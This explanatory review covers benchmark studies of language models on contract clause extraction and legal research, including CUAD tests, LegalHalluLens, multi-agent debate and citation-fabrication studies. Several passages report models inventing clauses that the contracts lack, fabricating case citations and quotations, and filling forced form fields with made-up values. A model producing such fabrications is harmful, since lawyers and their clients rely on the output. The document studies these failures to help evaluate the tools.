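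Tekin acknowledges the study's limits. It covers only one old model, the contracts used to set the cutoffs may have been in that model's training data, and Tekin corrected the scoring after seeing the original results. The 45.4% figure therefore does not reliably predict how a tool bought today would perform, but it does show what can happen when a developer sets a recall target that the model cannot reach.

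### Language models of 2025

Liu and colleagues ran the CUAD test questions on 19 language models from around mid-2025, four proprietary and 15 open-source. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models, but the results show how differently models with the same recall can behave.

The paper gives F1 and F2 scores without the precision and recall behind them. The two scores together are enough to work out both:

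1 / recall = (5 / F2 − 2 / F1) / 3

1 / precision = 2 / F1 − 1 / recall

GPT 4.1, for example, has an F1 of 0.641 and an F2 of 0.672, which gives a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an F1 of 0.497 and an F2 of 0.604, which gives a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.38. The method assumes that Liu and colleagues pooled their counts over all questions. If they averaged the scores of the 41 clause types instead, these recall and precision figures are rough.

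Liu and colleagues' false positives come only from questions with no answer, so their scores can also be used to calculate a false-positive rate, given the number of questions with and without an answer. They report 4,128 questions in total, but 41 questions about each of 102 contracts make 4,182. They do not explain the difference, though two digits may have been swapped. The table instead uses Tekin's counts for the same test contracts, which changes no rate by more than about one percentage point. Liu and colleagues report only the last column directly. It shows how often a model answered "no related clause" when there was one.

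| Model | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Wrong "no related clause" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 41% | 6% | 24.8% |
| GPT 4.1 | 60% | 69% | 20% | 7.1% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 59% | 70% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 62% | 32% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 71% | 48% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% | 31% | 84% | 0.0% |

GPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same recall, but Gemini returned about 1,410 clauses that do not exist and GPT 4.1 about 590. Gemini wrongly reported a clause as absent less often, about 14 times compared with 88 for GPT 4.1. Gemini therefore returned 11 extra false clauses for each wrong "no related clause" it avoided, a much better rate than DeBERTa's 31 false clauses for each extra clause found.

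The recall figures understate how often Gemini gave reviewers something useful, because they count incomplete answers as misses. Gemini returned something for almost 99% of the clauses that were present, though in about 28% of cases the answer was incomplete or wrong. A reviewer who sees half of the right clause can easily find the other half, so Gemini may have been the better of the two for lawyers who worry mainly about omissions. However, the scores don't separate answers that were merely incomplete from those that misreported the clause, which is the kind of error Yadav and Gurugubelli measured.

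Liu and colleagues call wrong "no related clause" answers "laziness" and single them out as a problem to fix. They have no matching measure for invented clauses, which leads them to misjudge Gemma 3 4B, whose 0.0% laziness rate they describe as "impressive". The model achieved that rate by almost always returning something, including for about 84% of the questions with no answer.

The same trade-off appears within a single model. When Qwen3 8B reasoned step by step before answering, its wrong "no related clause" answers fell from 24.8% to 11.0%, but its false-positive rate rose from about 6% to 14%. A better model can still reduce one error without increasing the other. GPT 4.1 had about the same false-positive rate as Llama 3.1 8B but wrongly reported clauses as absent a third as often.

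### Forms that leave no room for "none"

Liu and colleagues told every model that it could answer "no related clause". Many extraction tools instead have the model fill in a form, which may not allow for an absent clause. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested the effect of such forms outside law. It required thirteen models to describe the public reaction to social media posts, but gave them only the number of likes and replies, not the text of the replies.

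GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of trials when it could answer in ordinary prose, but in all 40 trials when the form required a value for sentiment. Adding "insufficient evidence" as an option reduced the rate to zero. The same option had little effect on the nine open-weight models, which still invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials. Gemma 3 4B's behaviour on CUAD looks similar, as it could also decline and rarely did.

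The type of field also affected whether the model invented an answer. In a second test, Usman gave GPT-5.5 records of customer calls that nobody had transcribed. It chose a mood for the customer from the fixed list in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation, because in a free-text field it could write that no quote was available. A contract form that asks for the type of renewal and offers only "automatic" and "by agreement" could likewise lead a model to choose one for a contract that does not renew. Adding "none" to the list is easy, but a legal team would still have to check that its model uses it.

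### Results from 2026

Newer models produce fewer false positives in the available tests, although these tests contain few questions about absent clauses or set a different task. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared Olava Extract, a small model trained for contract extraction, with five general models. They work for Onit, which makes Olava. Each model filled in 26 fields for each of 24 contracts, and lawyers had labelled 508 answers.

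| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 81.2% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.3% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6% | 90.2% |

Lincoln and colleagues say Olava's higher precision is particularly important in legal work because hallucinated output can create "significant downstream review burden, operational risk, and loss of trust", but they didn't measure any of these effects. Their figures imply that Olava returned about 107 fewer false items than GPT-5.4 and missed about 14 more true ones. On those numbers, GPT-5.4 is the better choice for any team that considers a miss more than about eight times as bad as a false item.

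It is also doubtful that the false items were mostly hallucinations. Lincoln and colleagues drew their contracts from a pool in which a first pass had found at least 22 of the 26 fields, so the models had few absent clauses to invent. Some of the scoring also required an exact match with the label, so a correct contract name with an extra word, for instance, would count as an error. Olava had been trained on tens of thousands of examples in the required format, while the general models were given none. With 24 contracts and a single run per model, the small gap between Olava and Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be due to chance.

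Smaller open-weight models still have trouble recognising that a contract does not settle a question. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) reports results for ten of them on ContractNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a statement. When the models reported a contradiction, they were right only 12% to 29% of the time, depending on the model. When they reported that the contract supported a statement, Gemma-4 E2B was right about 60% of the time and the larger Gemma-4 26B about 78%.

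The most recent results on CUAD's own clauses are much better. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested three agents, models that can search files and run code, on a collection of clauses taken from the CUAD contracts. The agents had to find every clause of four types, including exclusivity and governing law, each of which made up about 5% of the collection. GPT-6.1-Sol, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 all reached about 91% recall, with precision of 70%, 69% and 80% respectively.

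On a sample of 100 clauses, half of them relevant, the same agents had a precision of 98% to 100%. Prevalence alone could account for most of the difference, since a false-positive rate of 1% to 2% gives a precision of 70% to 80% when one clause in 20 is relevant. A vendor who tests on a balanced sample could therefore truthfully advertise near-perfect precision for a tool even if up to 30% of the clauses it returns in use are wrong.

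This task is easier than the one Liu and colleagues set, because the agents sorted clauses that somebody had already picked out. A false positive here is a real clause under the wrong heading, so the results do not show how often these agents would return a clause that the contract does not contain.

Many of the false positives may not be errors. Zhang and colleagues used another model, GPT-6.2-Sol, to review 100 of them from the CUAD task, and it classified the label as wrong in 59. If that share holds for the rest, the agents' actual precision was about 88% to 92%. No lawyer checked those classifications, and two of the three agents come from the same company as the reviewing model.

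Labelling errors explain less of the older results. The annotators are unlikely to have overlooked a non-disparagement clause in all 95 contracts where Tekin's model returned one. But as tools produce fewer false items, faulty labels account for a larger share of those counted, and for the best models, errors measured on CUAD may now reflect the annotators' mistakes as much as the models'.

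## Contract tests: wrong content and the direction of errors

*LegalHalluLens*, by Yadav and Gurugubelli, counts wrong content separately from missed clauses, unlike the other CUAD tests described so far. Yadav and Gurugubelli asked four models the 41 CUAD questions about all 510 contracts. Two of the models are commercial (Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) and two are open-weight (Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Each model processed the contracts three times, with nearly identical results, giving 249,252 answers in total.

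The models received each contract in full and answered all 41 questions at once. For each question, they had to copy out every relevant passage, including exceptions and cross-references, or mark the clause as absent. Yadav and Gurugubelli checked these present-or-absent decisions against the CUAD labels. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the content of each correctly found clause with the experts' labelled text and classified each mismatch under a heading such as "numeric", "scope" or "missing condition".

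### Invented clauses and missed clauses

The present-or-absent decisions do not depend on the judge, and they differ a good deal between models.

| Model | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Invented per contract | Missed per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.4% | 10.8% | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 18.0% | 2.1 | 2.4 |

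Yadav and Gurugubelli report the rates. The counts per contract also require the prevalence, which follows from a model's overall accuracy. Gemini got 14.4% of its present-or-absent decisions wrong, and its two error rates produce that figure only if about 32% of the questions have a clause to find:

0.32 × 4.5% + 0.68 × 19.1% = 14.4%

This is close to the 30% that Tekin counted in the 102 test contracts. An average contract therefore has about 13 clauses to find and 28 questions with no answer. Gemini invents a clause for 19.1% of those 28 questions.

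Llama has the highest accuracy of the four, 89.0%, and Gemini the lowest, 85.6%. But accuracy counts an invented clause and a missed one equally. Gemini invents about 3.2 more clauses per contract than Llama and misses about 1.8 fewer. Leaving content errors aside, Gemini is therefore better than Llama if missing a clause is more than about 1.8 times as bad as inventing one.

Adding GPT-5.2 to the comparison narrows the range in which each model is the best choice. Llama's errors do the least total harm if a miss is less than about 1.4 times as harmful as a false item. GPT-5.2 is the best choice between 1.4 and 2.2 times, and Gemini is the best above that. Qwen is not the best choice at any ratio.

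Few legal teams will find the costs of a miss and a false item that close to equal. In the earlier examples, a miss cost the buyer's lawyers about 120 times as much as a false item, while a miss cost the litigator less than a tenth as much as a false item. The buyer's lawyers should clearly choose Gemini, and the litigator should choose Llama. Over 300 contracts, Gemini would give the buyer's lawyers about 950 more invented clauses than Llama, which would take 32 hours to check at two minutes each, but it would also find about 530 real clauses that Llama misses.

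The threshold rises as clauses become rarer, because there are fewer misses to avoid and more opportunities to invent something. If both models kept their error rates at 5% prevalence, Gemini would be better than Llama only if a miss cost more than about 16 times as much as a false item, which is still far below the buyer's ratio of 120.

Averages across all 41 questions can also hide a serious weakness. Llama missed 18.0% of clauses overall but 52.8% of the numeric ones, which include liability caps and minimum purchase commitments. The judge accepted Llama's content for only 12.1% of the numeric clauses in the contracts. Yadav and Gurugubelli conclude that a model that fails to report liability caps is not a safe choice for compliance work, even if it rarely fabricates anything.

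### Content errors by type of clause

Among the clauses that a model correctly found, the judge rejected about half.

| Model | All found clauses | Numeric | Obligation | Factual | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 36.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | 70.3% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.1% | 66.8% | 69.1% | 39.3% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 46.9% | 35.1% |

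Yadav and Gurugubelli sorted the 41 questions into these four groups. The obligation group is the largest, with 27 questions about duties and rights such as exclusivity, assignment and change of control. Six temporal questions ask about details such as the expiration date and the notice period for ending a renewal. Five questions are numeric, and the three factual ones ask for the contract's title, parties and governing law.

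Rejection rates varied much more by clause type than by model. For every model, the judge rejected 65% to 74% of numeric and obligation clauses but only 29% to 35% of temporal ones. A buyer who knew only the overall rate would overestimate how often dates are rejected and underestimate how often liability caps are.

Obligations offer more opportunities for error than a single value such as an expiration date. A contract may require a supplier to compensate the buyer for certain claims, except in some circumstances, and only for products made before a certain date. A correct extraction has to preserve all of that. Rates also vary within the obligation group, from 42.7% for the right to end a contract without giving a reason to 88.6% for services owed after it ends. For change of control, the average across the four models was 68.3%.

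The high rate for numeric clauses is harder to interpret. Yadav and Gurugubelli attribute it to what the models have learned about typical amounts, but they grouped the results by type of clause, not type of error. An answer that gives the right quantity for a minimum purchase commitment but omits an exception therefore also counts as an error in the numeric group.

Newer models also do poorly on amounts of money, though not necessarily for the same reason. In the test by Lincoln and colleagues, no model had an F1 score above 0.70 on a contract's total value or above 0.48 on its annual value, while all of them scored at least 0.92 on governing law. If a contract does not state its annual value, the model has to work it out from other terms. The scoring also did not convert amounts to a common format, so a correct amount could lose marks for how it was written.

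Content errors hardly affect the choice between the four models, because each model makes between 6.0 and 6.4 of them per contract. If a content error counts as much as an invented clause, the point at which Gemini becomes better than Llama moves from 1.8 to 2.0, and the point at which it becomes better than GPT-5.2 moves from 2.2 to 2.6.

### The Risk Direction Index

Two models can make equally many content errors and still differ in what they get wrong. Yadav and Gurugubelli measure one such difference with what they call the Risk Direction Index, or RDI:

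RDI = (p_extra − p_missing) / 100

Here p_extra is the percentage of a model's content errors in which the model added a condition that the labelled text lacks, and p_missing is the percentage in which it omitted a condition that the text contains. A positive index means the model adds conditions more often than it omits them.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen have almost the same content error rate, 51.8% and 52.1%, but GPT-5.2's index is +0.161 and Qwen's is −0.202. Added conditions account for 21.0% of GPT-5.2's errors, and the formula implies that missing conditions account for 4.9%. For Qwen, the figures are 3.5% and 23.7%. So for every 100 clauses it finds, GPT-5.2 adds a condition to about 11 and omits one from two or three, while Qwen adds a condition to about two and omits one from about 12. Llama's index is close to Qwen's, at −0.190, and Gemini is nearly balanced, at −0.024.

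Yadav and Gurugubelli argue that the better direction of error depends on the work. For regulatory compliance, covenant monitoring and employment agreements, where a missed obligation creates liability, they consider GPT-5.2's positive index safer because reviewers can see what the model added and reject it. They prefer the opposite direction for legal operations teams, where false positives take up reviewers' time and reduce trust in the tool.

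This reasoning works better for whole clauses than for conditions. A clause that is missing a condition still appears in the output, so a reviewer who compares it with the contract can spot either a dropped or an added condition. Without that comparison, the reviewer will probably miss both.

The index also leaves out invented and missed clauses. GPT-5.2 and Qwen are nearly alike on those measures, and the small difference between them is in the opposite direction from the index. Qwen invents slightly more clauses than GPT-5.2 and misses slightly fewer. A legal operations team that chose Qwen over GPT-5.2 for its negative index would therefore have slightly more nonexistent clauses to reject.

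The index also does not show whether a model makes obligations look stricter or looser than they are. Yadav and Gurugubelli describe a positive index as overstating and a negative one as understating, but an omission can make an obligation look stricter. In the earlier example, dropping Harrow's consent from the assignment clause makes Pell's obligation look stricter. Yadav and Gurugubelli's own example of an omission, a non-compete clause that loses its 50-mile limit, has the same effect.

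### What the 52% figure measures

The judge labeled between 62% and 71% of each model's content errors as scope mismatches, which suggests that these results do not mean models make up half of what they report about real clauses. The judge's instructions list this label without defining it. It might apply to the non-compete clause without its 50-mile limit, but also to a passage that runs a sentence longer than the one the experts marked.

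For GPT-5.2, scope mismatches and added or missing conditions together make up at least 88% of the content errors. All other content errors, including wrong numbers, wrong dates and "may" in place of "shall", make up at most 12%, or about 6% of the clauses the model found. The remainder for Qwen is about the same size. The $5,000,000 liability cap in the earlier example would belong in this remainder. Wrong amounts could still be common among numeric clauses, since only five of the 41 questions are numeric.

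The judge also had no access to the contracts. It compared each answer only with the text that the CUAD annotators had marked, which for a single question averages about 0.25% of a contract. Suppose the model quotes Harrow's liability cap and adds an exception for fraud from a later clause, as its instructions require. If the annotators marked only the cap, the judge has to reject the answer even though the contract fully supports it, because the judge's rules require any exception in one text to appear in the other. Some of GPT-5.2's added conditions may be of this kind, in which case its positive index partly reflects quoting more text.

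The judge also requires an answer to match the label on the parties and their rights, every number and date, the strength of each obligation, and every exception. The original scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues accepts any passage that shares enough words with the label, so it would pass many answers that this judge rejects. A buyer's lawyer wants to know whether an answer would mislead someone who relied on it, and neither rule measures exactly that.

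Lawyers who graded answers against the contracts themselves found far fewer factual errors. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to score a model's answers to questions about contracts separately for correctness and relevance. The answers were typically fully correct more than 90% of the time, but only 48.2% were fully relevant. An answer could lose relevance marks by leaving out something important or including something unnecessary. The figures are not directly comparable with those in *LegalHalluLens*, which used different questions and a different model. They do show that a model's answers can be mostly true and still fail about half the time when omissions and unnecessary additions also count as errors.

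Their results also suggest caution with any judge, human or model. Two legal experts who scored the same answers on a five-point scale agreed on correctness only 77% of the time. Agreement rose to 88% when they assessed each statement separately. Scores from two standard tools that use a language model to check for factual errors had almost no correlation with the experts' scores. Those tools had no reference answer, whereas Yadav and Gurugubelli gave their judge one, which usually helps.

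A language model used as a judge can be too strict even with a reference. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, compares a model's grades with those of human raters. The model marked 37.9% of the answers wrong, and the raters 28.0%. In total, 10.8% of all answers were marked wrong by the model but correct by the raters, often because an answer was accurate but not specific enough. The reverse happened for 0.9%. If the same shares of the "wrong" and "correct" verdicts in *LegalHalluLens* were mistaken, GPT-5.2's content error rate would fall from 52% to about 38%. This is only an illustration, since the task and the judge were different.

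Yadav and Gurugubelli acknowledge that no human checked their judge's decisions and recommend comparing a sample with expert assessments. They argue that the gap between GPT-5.2 and Qwen on the Risk Direction Index is too large to be noise in the judging. That may be right, but their confidence intervals account only for chance variation in the sample. If the judge consistently penalizes models that quote more text, testing more contracts would not correct that bias. In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) finds that researchers often do little to validate such judges against humans.

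The 52% measures how often an answer differs from an expert's label under a strict rule, not how often an answer is fabricated. The false-acceptance rates are closer to a fabrication rate, and they range from 7.7% to 19.1% of the questions with no clause to find.

### A debate between copies of one model

Yadav and Gurugubelli also tested a way to reduce these errors. They had Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model not among the original four, answer the 41 questions about 120 of the contracts and then check its own answers in several roles.

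1. The model extracts the clauses from the contract in the usual way.
2. A "Skeptic" questions each answer. For an amount, it asks whether the figure appears word for word in the contract or is just a typical value for such clauses. For an obligation, it asks whether "shall" or "may" is correct and whether any exceptions are missing.
3. A "Supporter" defends the answer, using only exact quotations from the contract.
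4. If the Skeptic finds that the model picked the wrong clause entirely, a "Re-extractor" returns to the contract and tries again, but only once. If Skeptic and Supporter still disagree after two rounds, an "Arbiter" decides, and keeps the original answer unless the evidence against it is strong.
5. A "Verifier" searches the contract independently and checks whether the passage fits the definition of the clause.
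6. A "Judge" reads everything and makes the final decision. It can add a clause that the original extraction lacked only if the Verifier has confirmed it and the debate ended in agreement. It cannot delete a clause whose presence the Verifier has confirmed.

The Judge in the last step only decides what the system returns. Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored the results.

| Across 120 contracts | Before the debate | After the debate |
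|---|---|---|
| Invented clauses | 524 | 287 |
| Missed clauses (calculated from the rates) | about 240 | about 218 |
| Found clauses with content errors | 642 | 641 |

The debate removed 45% of the invented clauses, and the number of misses fell slightly. Prompts that tell a model not to invent things often don't reduce inventions without increasing misses. At the same rates, the buyer's lawyers would have about 590 fewer nonexistent clauses to reject across 300 contracts, saving around 20 hours at two minutes per clause. But the number of content errors stayed the same, at more than five per contract.

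With the debate, Gemma ranked ahead of GPT-5.2 on an average of five measures, but GPT-5.2 came first when the average gave more weight to recall. On the same 120 contracts, GPT-5.2 invented about 77 more clauses than Gemma and missed about 36 fewer. Again ignoring content errors, GPT-5.2 is therefore still the better choice for anyone who considers a missed clause more than about twice as bad as an invented one.

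Yadav and Gurugubelli credit the improvement to questions designed around the errors they had measured in the first experiment. The evidence for this is mixed. As they had predicted, the false-acceptance rate fell most for obligations, by 8.2 percentage points. It fell by only 3.6 points for numeric clauses, even though these had some of the highest content error rates in the first experiment.

The experiment also did not include an ordinary debate with general questions, so the results cannot separate the effect of the tailored questions from that of checking everything again. Skeptic and Supporter debated little, ending up in agreement on 99.94% of the answers and finishing 87.9% of the debates in one round. The requirement to quote the contract and the Verifier's separate search may have produced most of the effect. The experiment was run only once, with one model.

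### Why existence is easier to check than content

The Supporter has to quote a clause to show that it exists. If the contract contains no disparagement clause, the Supporter has nothing to quote, and the Verifier's search also finds nothing. Neither role has to interpret anything difficult, although a model can still mistake a similar clause for the one in question. Such mistakes may explain some of the 287 inventions that remained.

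Content is harder to check because a quotation can be accurate and still incomplete. The assignment clause may be subject to an exception 40 pages later, or depend on how the contract defines "affiliate". To notice the omission, a checker has to know what else belongs with the clause, which is what the model got wrong the first time. Yadav and Gurugubelli similarly explain that the Skeptic and the original extractor are the same model. Both therefore rely on the same learned patterns of what such clauses usually say, so the Skeptic is likely to miss the extractor's plausible mistakes.

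Other research on debates between copies of a model also suggests that the copies share errors. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same model answer general questions and then discuss their answers, and compared them with three copies that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Discussion improved accuracy over a simple majority vote by only about one percentage point in two of the three models tested, and by less in the third. Compared with reconsidering alone, it increased the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Agreement between the Skeptic and the Supporter is therefore weak evidence that an extraction is correct.

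Using a different model as the Skeptic may not be enough to solve the problem. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that groups of different models also frequently converged on wrong answers, and that accuracy often declined over successive rounds of debate.

Yadav and Gurugubelli's scoring method may also explain part of the result. The debate checks answers against the contract, while the scoring compares them with the CUAD labels. If an answer is faithful to the contract but quotes more than the annotators marked, the Skeptic has no error to find, and the scoring judge rejects the answer both before and after the debate. Since most content errors in the first experiment were scope mismatches, the debate may have had fewer real errors to correct than the 642 counted. To find out how many were real, someone would have to compare those answers with the contracts.

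The debate mainly removes errors that the buyer's lawyers could reject quickly and leaves the ones that take careful reading to detect. Yadav and Gurugubelli recommend that people review every numeric and obligation clause that a model returns. Those two groups cover 32 of the 41 questions, so lawyers would still need to review most of the output.

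## Tests of legal research tools and citation checkers

In the contract tests, the model received the document it had to report on. A legal research tool receives only a question and must first find the relevant cases and statutes among millions of documents. Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step selects a handful of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The search adds another source of error, because a model that summarises its sources faithfully can still give the wrong answer if the search returned an overruled case or one from another state.

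### Commercial tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools in the spring of 2024. They publicly registered their 202 questions before testing so that they could not select questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular court or date, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise. One of these asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

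The researchers graded every response by hand. An accurate response is correct and cites sources that support it. A hallucinated response contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support it. An incomplete response either fails to answer the question or gives a correct answer without a source. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, agreed with the researchers on 85% of a sample of 48 responses.

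| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | about 47% |

The last column is calculated from the others, and is approximate for Ask Practical Law AI because its published figures add up to only 98%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a review for legal researchers, reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when it answered without search. Retrieval reduced hallucinations but left many errors.

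Many of those errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. The Supreme Court held the opposite in that case. In another answer, the tool presented a company's announcement about its own policy as the court's ruling.

Both vendors disputed the results. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower rate, and quotes a legal technology blog's complaint that the vendors have not made their data public. It also advises caution about applying the 2024 figures today, because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have since released new products. But in April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations in a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters'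 newer tool, although the authorities cited were real.

### What refusals do to the rate

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of questions, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers. Refusals lower the hallucination rate here, as they did in the general-knowledge test described earlier.

Westlaw's figures illustrate the effect. If that tool had refused a random half of the questions, it would have been accurate on 21%, incomplete on about 62% and hallucinated on about 17%, which are almost exactly Ask Practical Law AI's results. Its hallucination rate would have halved, but each remaining answer would have been just as likely to contain an error.

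Ask Practical Law AI's many incomplete answers are probably due more to its smaller library than to caution. It searches only articles written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, while the other two tools also search cases and statutes.

This is the research version of the trade-off between precision and recall. Lexis+ AI's precision is 79% when incomplete responses are excluded, and the nearest equivalent of recall is its 65% accuracy on all questions. But a refusal usually does less harm than a missed clause, because the lawyer can see that the tool has not answered and can look elsewhere, whereas "no related clause" looks like a finding. The case for putting precision first is therefore stronger when omissions are visible.

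Some omissions in legal research also go unnoticed. Magesh and colleagues graded a response as correct if everything in it was true, even if it only partly answered the question. An answer that left out the leading case could therefore count as accurate. Readers can learn a good deal from their results about false statements but little about missing authorities, which could matter just as much to a lawyer preparing an argument.

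A tool can also give a partial answer instead of refusing. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that it should state the part of an answer that its sources support and ask for any missing facts. In their example of the appeal deadline, it could give both time limits and explain when each applies. Their small pilot used answers they had written themselves, so it does not show how often current tools do this.

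### From errors per claim to errors per answer

Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words at the same error rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained an error, instead of 21%. Length could therefore explain a little under half of the gap between the two tools.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) measured both rates directly. They split each answer into separate factual claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not address it. They compared eight systems, each combining one of four language models with one of two search methods, either BM25, which matches words, or E5, which compares numerical representations of meaning. The questions covered the GDPR, the European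 Union's data protection law, in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French.

If a fraction q of claims is unsupported, errors occur independently, and an answer contains n claims, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table compares this prediction with the measured rates for five of the systems on the 149 GDPR questions.

| Search method and model | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Answers with an error, predicted | Answers with an error, measured |
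|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 33% | 30.9% |
| E5, GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20.1% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 42% | 36.2% |
| E5, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 60% | 48.3% |

With BM25 and GPT-5, 1.5% of claims were unsupported, but a fifth of the answers contained at least one. For that share to fall to 5% with answers of the same length, only about one claim in 350 could be unsupported. Predicting the share of affected answers from the rate of unsupported claims usually gives a figure that is somewhat too high, because errors cluster. For example, one answer from the E5 and GPT-5 system contained eight unsupported claims.

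BM25 with GPT-5 and E5 with GPT-4 each had errors in 30 of 149 answers, but the first had half the error rate per claim because its answers were much longer. A reviewer who checked every claim would have to read about 2,670 claims from the first system and 1,030 from the second. The first system is therefore better only if the 11 extra claims per answer are useful to the reader, which hallucination rates do not measure. A vendor could lower its error rate per claim by adding true but unnecessary sentences.

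Das and colleagues repeated the test with 142 questions written by an outside legal expert. They report similar trends, with GPT models generally making fewer errors than Llama, but the best system changed. BM25 with GPT-5 had errors in 33.8% of its answers to the expert's questions, up from 8.3% on the original civil code questions, while E5 with GPT-4 had errors in only 8.5% of its answers to the expert's questions. A legal team could easily pick the wrong system if its own questions differ from those in a published test.

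Many of the new questions rested on a false premise. One question in the original set asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such rule. This is like asking for a clause that the contract lacks. On the expert's false-premise questions about the GDPR, BM25 with Llama made errors in 53.9% of its answers, BM25 with GPT-5 in 30.8%, and E5 with GPT-4 in 11.5%. In the test by Magesh and colleagues, however, the tools were most accurate on false-premise questions, perhaps because some of those premises were easier to recognise as false.

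Document extraction has the same problem. In a 2025 evaluation by Anna Guo and Arthur Souza Rodrigues, described in LLRX's research review, most tools answered as if a document contained an obligation when the question wrongly assumed it did. Tools also made up missing information, such as a blacked-out liability cap.

These results have some weaknesses. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, dates from August 2025, and Das and colleagues list expert review of the labels as future work. They also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. This rate should never exceed the ordinary one, but it does for several systems, so the stricter figures are hard to trust.

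### How lawyers compare

Lawyers make mistakes too, which matters when judging a tool that makes an error in a fifth of its answers. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 US legal research questions. Half of the overall score was for accuracy, which required a substantively correct answer with no incorrect elements.

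LLRX's review gives accuracy scores of 80% for ChatGPT, 78% to 81% for the specialist tools and 69% for the lawyers, though a press release from Alexi puts the lawyers' score at 71%. On either figure, the lawyers' answers failed the accuracy standard about one and a half times as often as the AI products' answers. A firm that checks AI research because a fifth of the answers are wrong has at least as good a reason to check its own staff's research.

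LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the overall scores of the four products were within four points of each other. ChatGPT had web search switched on, so the comparison does not show how a model would perform without retrieval. Accuracy dropped by 14 points on questions that required comparing the law of many states.

The Vals AI report does not show how the leading products perform, because the market leaders are absent from it, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. At least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to be better than the market average. Vals AI does not appear to have published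 a 2026 edition.

### Fabricated citations in newer models

Many people draft legal documents with a general chatbot instead of a research tool. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether newer versions of ChatGPT invent fewer cases. The researchers took court filings that contained fabricated citations, worked out what prompts could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight models that had each been ChatGPT's free default. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions.

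A citation counted as fabricated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models failed this test. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. These rates are minimums, because a citation to a real case that does not support the argument would pass.

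The models averaged about 11 citations per document, so a small change in the error rate per citation can affect many more documents. If errors were independent, a fabrication rate of 1.23% would put at least one fabricated citation in about 13% of documents of that length, and a rate of 6.57% would put at least one in about 53%. Newer models also cite more cases per document, which raises the chance further.

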